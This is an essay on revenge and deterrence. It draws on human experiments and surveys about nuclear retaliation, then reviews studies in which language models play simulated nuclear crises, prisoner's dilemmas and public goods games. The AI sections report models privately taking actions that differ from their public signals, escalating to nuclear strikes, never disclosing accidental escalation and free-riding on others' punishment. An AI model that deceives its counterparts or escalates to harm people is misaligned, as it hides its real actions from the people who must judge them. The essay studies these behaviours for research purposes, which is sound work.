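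In Kreps and Wilson's terms, this prime minister is a tough defender, who would rather fight than give way. Their model requires challengers to suspect that such defenders exist, but doesn't explain why they would exist. Frank argues that natural selection favoured passions such as rage because they bind people to their threats and promises.

The prime minister's temper can help deter the raiders only if they know about it, however, and anyone can claim to have a temper. The political scientists McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi recall in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’* (2017) how President Nixon tried to use such a claim during the Vietnam War. He told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he expected their leader to come to Paris within two days to beg for peace. The plan does not seem to have worked.

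In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) tested whether looking angry makes a threat more believable. Pairs of players bargained online over a dollar. One proposed how to split it, and the other could accept or leave them both with nothing. Before making an offer, the proposer read a demand from the other player, who was really an actress, and watched a short video of her face. When she demanded at least 70%, proposers offered more if she looked angry. When she demanded half, her expression made no difference, probably because people often reject less than half anyway and proposers already believed her.

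Anger therefore made a threat more credible only when there was reason to doubt it. But the actress was only pretending to be angry, so the result suggests a calm person can get some of the benefit by faking anger convincingly. If many people did this, observers would presumably learn to ignore angry faces.

*Credible Threats* (2025) offers a formal theory in which threats work through beliefs and emotions, sometimes where standard analysis predicts no effect. Making a threat may produce some of the anger that makes it credible, because someone who has given a clear warning expects others to heed it and is more frustrated when they don't.

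*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory depends on David Gauthier's view that rational people will keep a commitment even when they would gain by breaking it, and that critics have refuted this view. If so, Frank can't show that the prime minister is rational to bomb the raiders once they have come. But her temper could still deter them, since they care only about what she will do.

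### Do people punish for its own sake?

Experiments can partly separate the wish for revenge from the belief that revenge will be useful. People can apparently want revenge more without thinking it any more useful. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* reports studies in which researchers reminded Israelis of their own mortality and asked about retaliating for an attack. The reminder strengthened their wish to restore justice only when the attack had caused fairly severe harm, and it had no significant effect on motives based on costs and benefits.

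People in laboratory experiments have also spent money to punish uncooperative partners, according to work by Fehr and Gächter (2002) and others cited in Benard, Berg and Mize's *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior?* They may do this partly because they expect to enjoy it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011) describes a Swiss study of people whose partners had kept money they were supposed to share. While the victims considered whether to punish, brain scans showed a burst of activity in the caudate nucleus, which processes rewards and also responds to cocaine.

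Retaliating may not bring the pleasure people expect. McDermott and colleagues note that in some studies most people felt worse afterward. This doesn't make the threat less believable, because a person who wrongly expects to enjoy revenge will still take it. But it makes satisfaction a poor reason for a government to retaliate.

Voters' feelings about revenge may affect whether their country goes to war. Liberman (2006), in *An Eye for an Eye*, used support for the death penalty as a rough measure of retributive values and found evidence that these values shaped public opinion about the Gulf wars of 1991 and 2003. Stein (2015), in *War and Revenge*, argues that some democracies are more belligerent than others partly because their citizens believe more strongly in revenge, which makes their leaders more likely to start conflicts.

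A vengeful public therefore both helps and hinders a government that wants to deter. Its neighbours have more reason to believe that it will retaliate, but also more reason to fear an attack they did nothing to provoke. That fear can weaken deterrence, because a threat deters only if the other party expects to be safer by complying.

### American opinion on nuclear strikes

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) reports a July 2015 survey that put Americans in a position like President Truman's in 1945. In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could order a march on Tehran that might kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war. About 60% of the sample approved of dropping the bomb even if it would kill 2 million civilians.

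Belief in retribution was strongly related to support for the strike, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Most of those who favoured the strike also held the Iranian people partly responsible, because they had not overthrown their government. People who want to punish seem to accept collective guilt readily, however weak the moral case for it may be.

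Later surveys found less support. In *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020) gave the same story to 444 Americans, and only 34.2% approved of the strike. Approval was almost the same whether the bomb would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. Their online sample had roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so it is hard to compare directly with the earlier one, and Slovic and colleagues say that samples, wording and current events all affect the approval rate.

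Carpenter and Montgomery repeated a key question from Sagan and Valentino's survey with some variations and concluded that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life (*The Stopping Power of Norms*, 2020). Approval fell when they asked people about law and ethics first. More than 80% of Americans in their survey said civilians should never be the object of attack (UMass Amherst, *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*).

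The overall level of support varies, but the link with punitive attitudes has held up. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 2,957 Americans that scored people on eight attitudes, including support for the death penalty, belief in hell and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive third or so were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to prefer a nuclear strike.

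| Punitive attitudes held | Democrats preferring a strike that kills 100,000 | Republicans preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 10% | 23% (only 13 people) |
| Two to four | 33% | 38% |
| Five or more | 47% | 47% |

The scale also includes questions about gun ownership, abortion and the southern border, so it measures more than vengefulness. But it doesn't just measure party loyalty, because Democrats and Republicans with equally punitive attitudes gave similar answers.

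The same survey also contains evidence against the idea that people take revenge without calculating. Iran attacked first in every version of the story, but the versions differed in how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued. With 40,000 lives at risk, half of the respondents preferred the bomb that would kill 100,000 Iranians. When the story mentioned no American deaths, only about one in seven did, and support did not exceed 20% even among the most punitive people. Protecting their own side evidently mattered more to many people than hurting the other. Women were more willing than men to use the bomb whenever it would save soldiers, and less willing when the story mentioned no deaths.

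A government whose threat has failed may have nobody left to protect, and the version without American deaths is closest to its position in that respect. But the survey asked calm people to imagine a war, and people who had just lost their families would be much angrier. Sagan and Valentino similarly note that their own experiment could not recreate the emotions of 1945.

Support also depended on which options people saw. Among people who first saw only the strike that would kill 2 million, 28% preferred it to the ground war. When the researchers added the smaller strike, 40% chose one bomb or the other. Some called the smaller one a bargain. An adviser who offers an angry president a limited reprisal alongside a terrible one may therefore make the president more likely to retaliate at all.

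### Revenge as a nuclear deterrent

McDermott and colleagues believe that few people doubt a devastated country would launch its missiles, and they think the wish for revenge explains why. In their account, this wish evolved because our ancestors lived in small groups without police, where those who struck back hard were less likely to be attacked again. People therefore inherited a desire for revenge that they feel without any thought of deterrence, and they readily recognise it in others.

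The wish for revenge would explain why some threats are more believable than others. An ally may station a few soldiers in a threatened country even though they could not stop an invasion. According to McDermott and colleagues, the soldiers' deaths would cause the anger that makes a larger war likely. By contrast, they suggest that a red line may lack credibility when crossing it does no real harm to the country that drew it. They give President Obama's warning about chemical weapons in Syria as an example.

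They distinguish revenge from milder retaliation, which they call negative reciprocity. In their view, anger leads people to hit back in proportion so that the other side will treat them better in future, while hatred makes them want the enemy to suffer or disappear. They cite an experiment on the Arab–Israeli conflict in which making people angry increased their interest in compromise and making them feel hatred reduced it. A border reprisal motivated by anger may therefore leave room for a settlement, but the revenge that makes a nuclear threat believable probably does not.

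Their article presents no new data, and its claim that few people doubt nuclear retaliation is hard to test. But even a chance of revenge of little more than 1% may be enough to deter an all-out attack. Suppose the attacker sees a 20% chance that the victim's leader would want revenge, and a 50% chance that the leader would survive and the officers would obey. The chance of retaliation is then 10%, well above that level.

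The same 10% chance of punishment would not stop a raider who would gain as much from an unpunished raid as he would lose from a punished one. To be deterred, he would have to expect punishment at least half the time. The wish for revenge is therefore most useful for deterring all-out nuclear war, where reputation is least useful. It fails against attackers nobody can find, such as a terrorist group with no territory, because victims who want revenge may not know where to strike.

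### What revenge teaches observers

If observers already expect a government to take revenge, they learn little when it does. Suppose they are 90% sure that the government is vengeful and will always punish, and they think a calculating government would punish half the time. After a punishment, their confidence that it is vengeful rises only to about 95% under Bayes' rule, so killing people to show vengefulness does little to change what observers believe.

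Observers would learn more from restraint than from retaliation, as in the early rounds of Kreps and Wilson's model, if they think a government may lack the wish for revenge. If they believe, as McDermott and colleagues do, that everyone has the instinct for revenge, they will look for another reason why the government did not retaliate. They might conclude that it had too few missiles, or that the attack did too little harm to make anyone angry. They would then still expect revenge for a serious attack.

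Observers may also judge the motive for a punishment by its timing. McDermott and colleagues think that other powers would probably have accepted an Austrian invasion of Serbia immediately after Archduke Franz Ferdinand's assassination in 1914. Austria-Hungary waited about six weeks, and by then the attack looked like a calculated attempt to change the balance of power. We can't know how Russia would have reacted to a faster invasion. Still, a government that punishes at once may convince others that it was angry, but it may also find it harder to punish the right people than if it had waited for its lawyers and intelligence officers.

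### Feuds

Frank began his book with a massacre in which members of one American family, the Hatfields, killed members of another, the McCoys. As Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* points out, the killers' revenge was self-defeating, because it led to revenge against them. A temper protects people while others are afraid of it, but it harms them once others attack anyway, especially if the attackers have tempers too. Feuds also spread. McDermott and colleagues observe that avengers often hold a whole group responsible for what one member did, which gives people who had no part in the first offence a reason to join in.

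A weaker opponent may yield to an aggressor at first and return better armed. Benard and colleagues recount a dispute in Corsica in the 1850s in which a small man threatened a larger one with a rock and then with a knife. The larger man disarmed him both times. The small man then borrowed a rifle, came back and shot the larger man dead.

The researchers studied such cases by having students compete for 50 points in each of 35 rounds. A player could challenge or defer. If both players challenged, one won the 50 points and the other lost 100. Before each round, players could pay for extra strength, which improved their chance of winning a fight. The students' opponents were really a computer program, which let the researchers control who had been aggressive in the previous meeting.

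| Price of extra strength | Chance of challenging a partner who had deferred | Chance of challenging a partner who had been aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| 75 points | 58% | 46% |
| 25 points, first experiment | 73% | 70% |
| 25 points, second experiment | 60% | 55% |
| 10 points | 85% | 70% |

A partner's aggression deterred players when strength was very expensive or very cheap. At the middle price, its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Players never challenged aggressive partners more often than peaceful ones, so the experiments found no sign of revenge. But at the middle price in the second experiment, players prepared more for a fight with aggressive partners, buying extra strength 37% of the time against them and 26% of the time against others.

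The students were competing for points, and Benard and colleagues suggest that the game may not have made them morally outraged. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people act when frightened than when furious. Even so, it gives a government reason to ask, before retaliating, how easily the other side could rearm.

Punishers may also do badly even when no feud follows. Anna Dreber and co-authors found in 2008 that people who used costly punishment in a laboratory game tended to earn less. But Jillian Jordan and co-authors reported in 2016 that people place more trust in those who punish on someone else's behalf. This makes sense, because a person who gives up money to punish a thief for robbing a stranger seems to dislike theft even when he is not the victim. A government that bombs its own attacker gives much weaker evidence that it can be trusted, since dishonest governments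 resent being attacked too.

The vengeful prime minister's temper may have served her country well by preventing many raids over the years. But if raiders come anyway, perhaps because they have never heard of her, she will still spend $8 million on a strike that prevents nothing. The raids she prevented earlier don't make these raiders any guiltier. What they deserve depends on what they did, and would be the same if they had attacked a country with an even-tempered prime minister.

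## Do AI models punish, and do they judge each other by past behaviour?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from large amounts of human text, including Cold War histories and writing on deterrence theory. They may therefore have picked up the human habit of retaliating and the belief that a threat's credibility depends on the threatener's record. Researchers can put the same model through the same crisis many times and read the reasons it gives, which they can't do with a president. They usually find that models react to what an opponent did earlier, but few of their experiments examine punishment that leaves the punisher worse off.

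### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear warheads and the other a much larger army.

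Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, signalled what it intended to do, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional attacks, to a nuclear strike on the enemy's capital. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with the first actual use of a nuclear weapon at 450, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Whichever side chose the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

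Because signals and actions were separate, each model built up a record of keeping or breaking its word, and its opponent could see that record.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponents' ratings that called its resolve highly credible | 46% | 51% | 26% |
| Uses of nuclear weapons after which the opponent de-escalated | 1 of 12 | 2 of 7 | 1 of 9 |

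Threats seldom made opponents de-escalate. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration and using them, and opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them. They did so even less often after a nuclear weapon was used, in 18% of cases according to the main text and 14% according to the detailed count in the table. The models also issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents de-escalated after 27% of them.

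These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The scoring also discouraged de-escalation, since a side that answered a nuclear threat with something milder lost territory. Many of the threats were attempts at compellence, because one side in every game played the aggressor and was trying to take something.

Believing an opponent's threats did not make the models more careful either. When Claude played itself, both sides had high credibility, yet the first nuclear move came on the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. GPT-5.2 also rated itself highly credible when it played itself, but neither side used a nuclear weapon in all 40 turns. There was only one game of each kind, so the difference may be due as much to the models' general caution as to credibility.

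### Did following through help?

According to Payne, the few successes involved threateners that had already shown they would follow through. Past actions theory, the view that leaders judge a threat by whether the threatener kept earlier ones, predicts this. But the table above doesn't fit the theory very well. GPT-5.2 had often done less than it threatened, and its nuclear strikes made opponents de-escalate more often than Claude's did. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's strikes worked because they came as a surprise. There were only four successes in all, so either explanation could be right.

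The sample of conditional threats is larger. GPT-5.2 issued 241 and frequently failed to carry them out, while Claude issued 34 and kept closer to its word. Opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's, a smaller gap than we would expect if breaking threats makes later ones less effective. Opponents wrote that GPT-5.2's threats were hollow, so its record had affected what they thought of it, but they gave way to it about as often as to Claude. Claude could still have a moderate advantage, because 34 threats are too few to rule out a difference of ten percentage points.

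GPT-5.2's restraint seems to have had a larger effect than its broken threats. In the games without deadlines it signalled caution, acted cautiously, and lost all four of its games against other models, although Payne notes that it had the stronger nuclear forces. The high ratings for its resolve meant that opponents trusted it to do what it signalled, which was usually to hold back. Claude pressed harder, describing it as a systematic bluffer that had "consistently de-escalated below their signals".

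This looks like the kind of reputation that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found in their statistics on disputes, where countries that had yielded faced more challenges. However, under the game's scoring, a passive player lost territory every time its opponent did something more violent, so GPT-5.2 would have lost these games even to an opponent that ignored its record. Claude's written reasons suggest that the record encouraged it to escalate, but the game was never run with the record hidden to test whether Claude would have escalated anyway.

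### When the deadline changed the incentives

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its median highest action rose from 175, which meant moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900, among the gravest threats of strategic attack. It won six of its eight deadline games against other models, partly because they still predicted that it would show restraint.

In one game, both sides were told that they had 20 turns and that defeat would mean the overthrow of their government. GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. On the 18th it made a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini noted its opponent's "say-do gaps" and predicted another conventional move, partly because it expected its own nuclear superiority to deter GPT-5.2. On the 19th turn GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes, and a random accident built into the game turned them into an all-out nuclear attack.

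Claude made a similar mistake in a game of 12 turns. By the 11th turn it was close to total victory. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

Past actions theory describes fairly well how these models judged each other. Gemini and Claude both relied on GPT-5.2's record, though Gemini also considered the balance of forces. But they would have done better to follow current calculus theory, which holds that a threat is believable if the threatener has the power and the interest to carry it out. GPT-5.2 could be patient while more turns remained. Once the last turn was near and it was losing, patience meant certain defeat. Argentina's government made much the same mistake over the Falklands as Gemini and Claude made here.

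Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadlines from the rest of each scenario. In several of the games with deadlines, the models were also told that their state or government might not survive. That doesn't greatly affect the comparison between the two theories, since a threat to survival changes a player's interests just as a deadline does.

### A memory supplied by the design

The models' notes constantly mention credibility and past conduct, whereas Press found that American and British officials seldom mentioned Khrushchev's missed deadlines when they privately discussed what he would do. The simulation drew the models' attention to these subjects, so the contrast doesn't show that AI models care more about the past than people do. On every turn, the simulation showed each model what its opponent had signalled and done over the previous five turns. It kept showing the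 worst deceptions for longer, and it required the model to rate its opponent's credibility before doing anything else. One leader's profile listed credibility among his main concerns, and one scenario included a warning that backing down would cause allies to defect.

In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) says he wanted to explore how far the models trusted an enemy and what they remembered of its earlier actions, so some reliance on the past was part of the design. The memory covered earlier turns of the same crisis, not earlier crises, and there was no later dispute in which a reputation could have been useful.

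The models had the record of past behaviour but used it rather crudely. Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time when the stakes were low. At the middle levels of escalation it did something more violent than it had announced 70% of the time, and at the highest levels 60% of the time. Opponents could have noticed that Claude's signals were reliable only when the stakes were low, but Payne found that they never adapted.

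The models also misread accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with a more severe one, and only that model knew. This happened on 46 turns. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. Payne cites Mercer, whose theory predicts that observers will attribute an adversary's unwelcome act to its character. The opponents had little other information, but the game had also made them escalate by accident, so they might have guessed that it could happen to the other side.

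No model used any of the eight options for making a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possibility is that a model that conceded would have lost territory and gained no reward. Because no model openly gave in, the games provide no evidence of what would happen to one that did.

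The setting may also explain much of the violence. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players into a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The two states avoided war, and did so again when one was given more nuclear weapons. The states used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they don't know which difference mattered.

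Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. Because GPT-5.2 behaved so differently with and without a deadline, we can't assume that its successors will treat threats the same way.

### Retaliation in repeated games

Simpler games give far more data on how models respond to being wronged. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The exploited player can then forgive its opponent by cooperating in the next round, or retaliate by defecting.

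| Player | Forgave, in a tournament of mostly simple programs | Forgave, in a tournament of mostly language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | did not play | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 9% |
| A program that guesses its opponent's strategy | not shown | 4% |

The models took account of how their opponents had behaved. In both tournaments, they nearly always cooperated again after a round of mutual cooperation. In about three-quarters of their sampled explanations, GPT and Gemini discussed what sort of opponent they were facing. But each model saw only its history with its current opponent, so no player could gain a reputation with observers by retaliating.

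Retaliation in this game also differs from carrying out a failed threat because the punisher gives up nothing. A player that defects always earns more in that round than it would by cooperating, whatever the other player does, whereas the government that bombs an empty depot pays $8 million. If the models were punishing to improve later behaviour, we would expect them to retaliate more when the game was likely to last longer. Gemini retaliated more when the game was likely to end sooner. It forgave 3.4% of the time when each round had a 10% chance of being the last, and 1.7% of the time when the chance was 25%. At 75% it never forgave and hardly ever cooperated. It seems to have been taking the larger immediate payoff rather than trying to improve later behaviour.

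The same problem is clearer in an earlier experiment. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. This may not have been a grudge, because GPT-4 defected in every round when it was told beforehand that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. Because it knew how many rounds there were, defecting every time also earned it the most points.

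Like people, GPT-4 became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. This suggests that it treated an offence differently when the offence might be weak evidence of what the offender was like. None of the models in the nuclear game did this when an opponent escalated by accident.

All these models are now old, and some were small even for their time. Their results still give a reason to doubt that a company's models have a fixed attitude to punishment. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving player in the prisoner's dilemma, while Claude Sonnet 4 was the most relentless in the nuclear crises without deadlines.

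### Costly punishment in groups

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows and everyone shares it equally, so the group does best if all contribute, but each member does best by keeping its own tokens and still taking a share of the fund. Experimenters often add a second stage in which members can spend tokens to fine each other. Fining is much closer to carrying out a threat, because the punisher loses tokens and can't change the contribution it is punishing.

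Among people, the chance to punish usually makes the group more cooperative. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with human players and finds no such benefit for the models at any size tested. Calling the fine a "punishment" instead of a "deduction" did not reduce contributions, and at some model sizes "punishment" produced the highest contributions of the four labels tried. One 32-billion-parameter model aimed its fines at members who contributed little, but the study could not establish that larger models generally choose their targets better.

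If agents in general were this indifferent to the prospect of a fine, the drop in a later party's chance of challenging (d in the rule of thumb) would be about zero, and punishing for the sake of reputation would be pointless. However, fines in this game come without warning. An agent that has read "I will fine anyone who gives less than ten tokens" may find it easier to connect the punishment with what it did.

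Models may also leave the punishing to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose in each round between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. Punishers gave up a token for each unit of punishment, so an agent that cared only about its own tokens would prefer that others do the punishing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became free-riders. An agent whose own threat has failed is in a somewhat different position because its own credibility is in doubt, but part of the benefit of punishing still goes to others whom the same offender might have attacked.

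Reputation without costly punishment has done better. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested agents could publish praise and complaints about each other at no cost, and they read these messages before deciding how to treat a new partner. This gossip sustained cooperation when the game had no fixed end. So agents can judge a stranger by what it did to somebody else, as Schelling's argument about Berlin and California requires of an observer. But the reputation was for cooperating, and an agent can be known for that without anyone believing its threats. The study leaves costly punishment to future work.

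*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) simulates a market of 18 agents that trade for 200 rounds. An agent can give up 1 unit of its own earnings to destroy 3 of another's. Every agent learns of the punishment, but the punisher stays anonymous. This may deter cheats, but it prevents any agent from acquiring a reputation for punishing.

### What a direct test would need

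None of these studies isolates the effect of carrying out a threat. In the nuclear crises, models that followed through also tended to be more aggressive in other ways. The prisoner's dilemma involved no threats, and in the public goods game no player later decided whether to challenge the punisher. A proper test would hold a threatener's power and interests fixed, vary only whether it carried out an earlier threat, and measure what the next opponent does.

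Suppose an agent has promised to cut off any supplier that sells its data. One supplier does so anyway. In half of the runs the agent cuts it off, at some cost to itself, and in the other half it does nothing. A second, uninvolved supplier then reads an account of what happened, which is identical in all runs except for the agent's response. It learns how much business the agent controls and how much the agent would lose by cutting off another supplier, then decides whether to sell the data itself. The difference between the two halves in how often the second supplier sells is d.

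Renshon and colleagues ran a similar test on people, varying whether Country A had stood firm, but they asked volunteers to estimate what Country A would do, not to choose whether to challenge it. The supplier test would also avoid a weakness of the statistics on disputes, because the data has already been sold and the agent can't recover anything by punishing.

Two more versions would help to explain the result. In one, the agent cuts off the first supplier without threatening it first. If the second supplier is equally deterred, then the agent's harshness deterred it, and the threat in the original version made no difference. In the other, the agent's record stays the same but its power or its stake changes, which would show how much the record matters compared with the factors in current calculus theory. Payne's simulation asked for credibility ratings before decisions, but the researchers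 should not ask the supplier for any before it decides.

They would also need many runs. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios about nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2. Each was a single multiple-choice question with no opponent, so the benchmark doesn't test the effect of reputation, but it does show how much the models' answers vary. When the same question was asked five times with the options in random order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts about escalation. If punishing lowered the share of suppliers that sell from 40% to 30%, a researcher would need about 350 independent choices in each half of the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the total number of conditional threats in the 21 nuclear games.

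The same set-up could test whether a model punishes to protect its reputation. The model would take the place of the agent whose threat has failed, and the researchers would vary whether other suppliers learn what it does. A model that punishes only to protect its reputation should let the offence pass when no other supplier will find out. If it still punishes at a loss to itself, it must have some other reason, perhaps a belief that the supplier deserves it or a habit of doing what it said it would do.

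## Would punishment build a useful reputation among AI agents?

AI agents are AI systems that act for someone with little supervision, for example by buying goods or negotiating contracts. Suppose an agent that buys for a shop warned that it would cut off any supplier that sold the shop's data, and one supplier sold it anyway. Reputation gives the agent a reason to carry out its threat only if later suppliers learn of the punishment, connect it with the warning, and expect the same treatment.

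### Who has the reputation?

When a government punishes, observers know who did it and can be fairly sure that the same country will exist next year. It is harder to identify an AI agent or be sure that it will persist. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of technical standards, notes that agents have no fingerprints or other biometric features. Engineers therefore treat them as short-lived, replaceable software and link them cryptographically to the people or organisations they act for.

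*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one conversation or job for one user. The ID could link to past incidents involving that instance, its user, one version of the model, or every version. A record of the instance alone would be the most precise, but useless once the job ended.

A record of the model would last longer, and a popular model may be running as millions of copies. But these copies have different users and instructions, so a supplier that sees one copy punish learns little about what another would do for a different shop. The shop that bore the loss from punishing would also share any benefit with everyone else who uses the model, so its agent would have a reason to leave the punishing to others.

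The reputation is most useful if it belongs to the shop, because the shop will probably still be trading next year. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents are not legal entities, and suggest linking an agent's actions to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. Suppliers could then judge the shop regardless of which agent it used, as drivers judge Schelling's insurance company regardless of which employee handles the claim.

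The shop may replace the model behind its agent overnight. *IDs for AI Systems* proposes that a new model would get a new system ID, and a further-trained model would get an ID linked to the original's. A reopened conversation would keep its ID, since earlier incidents might help explain its behaviour. But a user could escape an old record by manually copying the conversation into a new one.

Updating an agent's model is a little like changing a leader. The reputation should survive if the shop wrote the rule about cutting off suppliers and each model just follows it, but if the old model decided to punish on its own, observers have much less reason to expect the same of the new one. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that uses the program as the identity and proves which code ran. This prevents anyone from secretly substituting another program, but it also means that an updated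 program counts as a different one. The prototype also identifies the operator, whose record is the only one that could continue unbroken after an update.

### Keeping an honest record

IDs would make reputation systems possible among AI agents, like those on online marketplaces where buyers and sellers know each other only by pseudonyms. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) recommend IDs for this reason in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They accept that an agent could also use such a system to become known for carrying out threats even when it loses by doing so. But the agent would have to absorb those losses and avoid punishment by others, so they expect this strategy to fail in many cases.

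The record would also need to show why the shop's agent cut off the supplier. A database of incidents might show only that it did so suddenly, which could look like a malfunction or a broken contract. Later suppliers would recognise the cutoff as a kept threat only if the record included the warning and the sale of the data, and the accused supplier has a strong reason to deny the sale. The shop may also want to keep its list of suppliers from its competitors.

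Attackers could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one, or attach somebody else's to their own agent. Encryption and digital signatures can prevent much of this, but they can't show that a recorded dispute was genuine. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns of people who create many false identities to undermine a network. The shop could likewise create a fake supplier, accuse it of selling data and cut it off, gaining a reputation for harshness while giving up almost nothing. Linking each agent to a legal identity would make this harder.

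Whoever certifies the records may also do it badly. The company TrustARC certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study found the certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

Wiping a record may be easier than forging one. An agent that lets an offence pass can abandon its ID and start again, while an agent that has punished somebody will keep its ID. Observers would then see many records of punishment and many new IDs, but few records of letting an offence pass. They should be suspicious of newcomers, but they couldn't tell which ones had let an offence pass before. Doing so would therefore damage an agent's reputation less than it damages a government's, because a government can't take on a new identity each time.

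### Reading a threat in the code

People have to infer what a government would do from its behaviour, but in principle they could find out what a computer program would do by reading it. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how much difference this makes in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his game, each player submits a program to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. With the payoffs from Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, both players would ordinarily defect and earn 1 point each.

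Tennenholtz's program compares the texts of the two submitted programs, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, each earns 3. If one player submits a different program in the hope of earning 5, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium.

The result extends to games with any number of players. The shared program contains an agreed plan and a separate punishment for each player. Each punishment is the combination of moves by the other players that keeps that player's payoff as low as they can force it. If one player submits a different program, all the others inflict that player's punishment. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives every player at least as much as its punishment would. Game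 theorists already knew that players could sustain similar outcomes in repeated games by punishing each other in later rounds, but one round is enough when players can read the programs.

In this equilibrium, nobody ever carries out the punishment. It deters the other players because they have read it. If suppliers could read the code of the shop's agent and found an instruction to cut off anyone who sells data, with no exceptions, they would learn nothing more from watching the agent do it. The punishment would not lower a later supplier's chance of selling data, so d, which measures that drop in the rule of thumb, would be zero. The agent would still cut off an offender because its code left it no alternative, but the shop would gain no reputation.

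Real agents are much harder to read than this. Hammond and colleagues report that this kind of mutual transparency has no practical uses yet. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from them how it would treat a dishonest supplier. Tennenholtz's program is also fragile. It cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so an extra space in one program's text would make both defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that occasionally cooperates unconditionally and otherwise does what its opponent would do against it.

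Suppliers could instead test a copy of the shop's agent in a mock dispute. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that very advanced AI systems might let others inspect copies of them until everyone understood what commitments they had made. The inspectors would need proof that the copy was genuine and had the same instructions and memory as the original. An agent might also refuse an inspection that would expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that reveal private information only on certain conditions, such as a promise not to exploit it.

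Being able to read an agent's code may not be enough to predict what will happen. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes two hypothetical robots that play the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the other will press the button its program selects. The shop's manager could likewise shut down the agent just before it cut off a valuable supplier, and suppliers would then learn that the code did not bind the shop. Letting the punishment go ahead would show that the manager doesn't interfere, so reputation remains a reason to punish as long as somebody can override the code.

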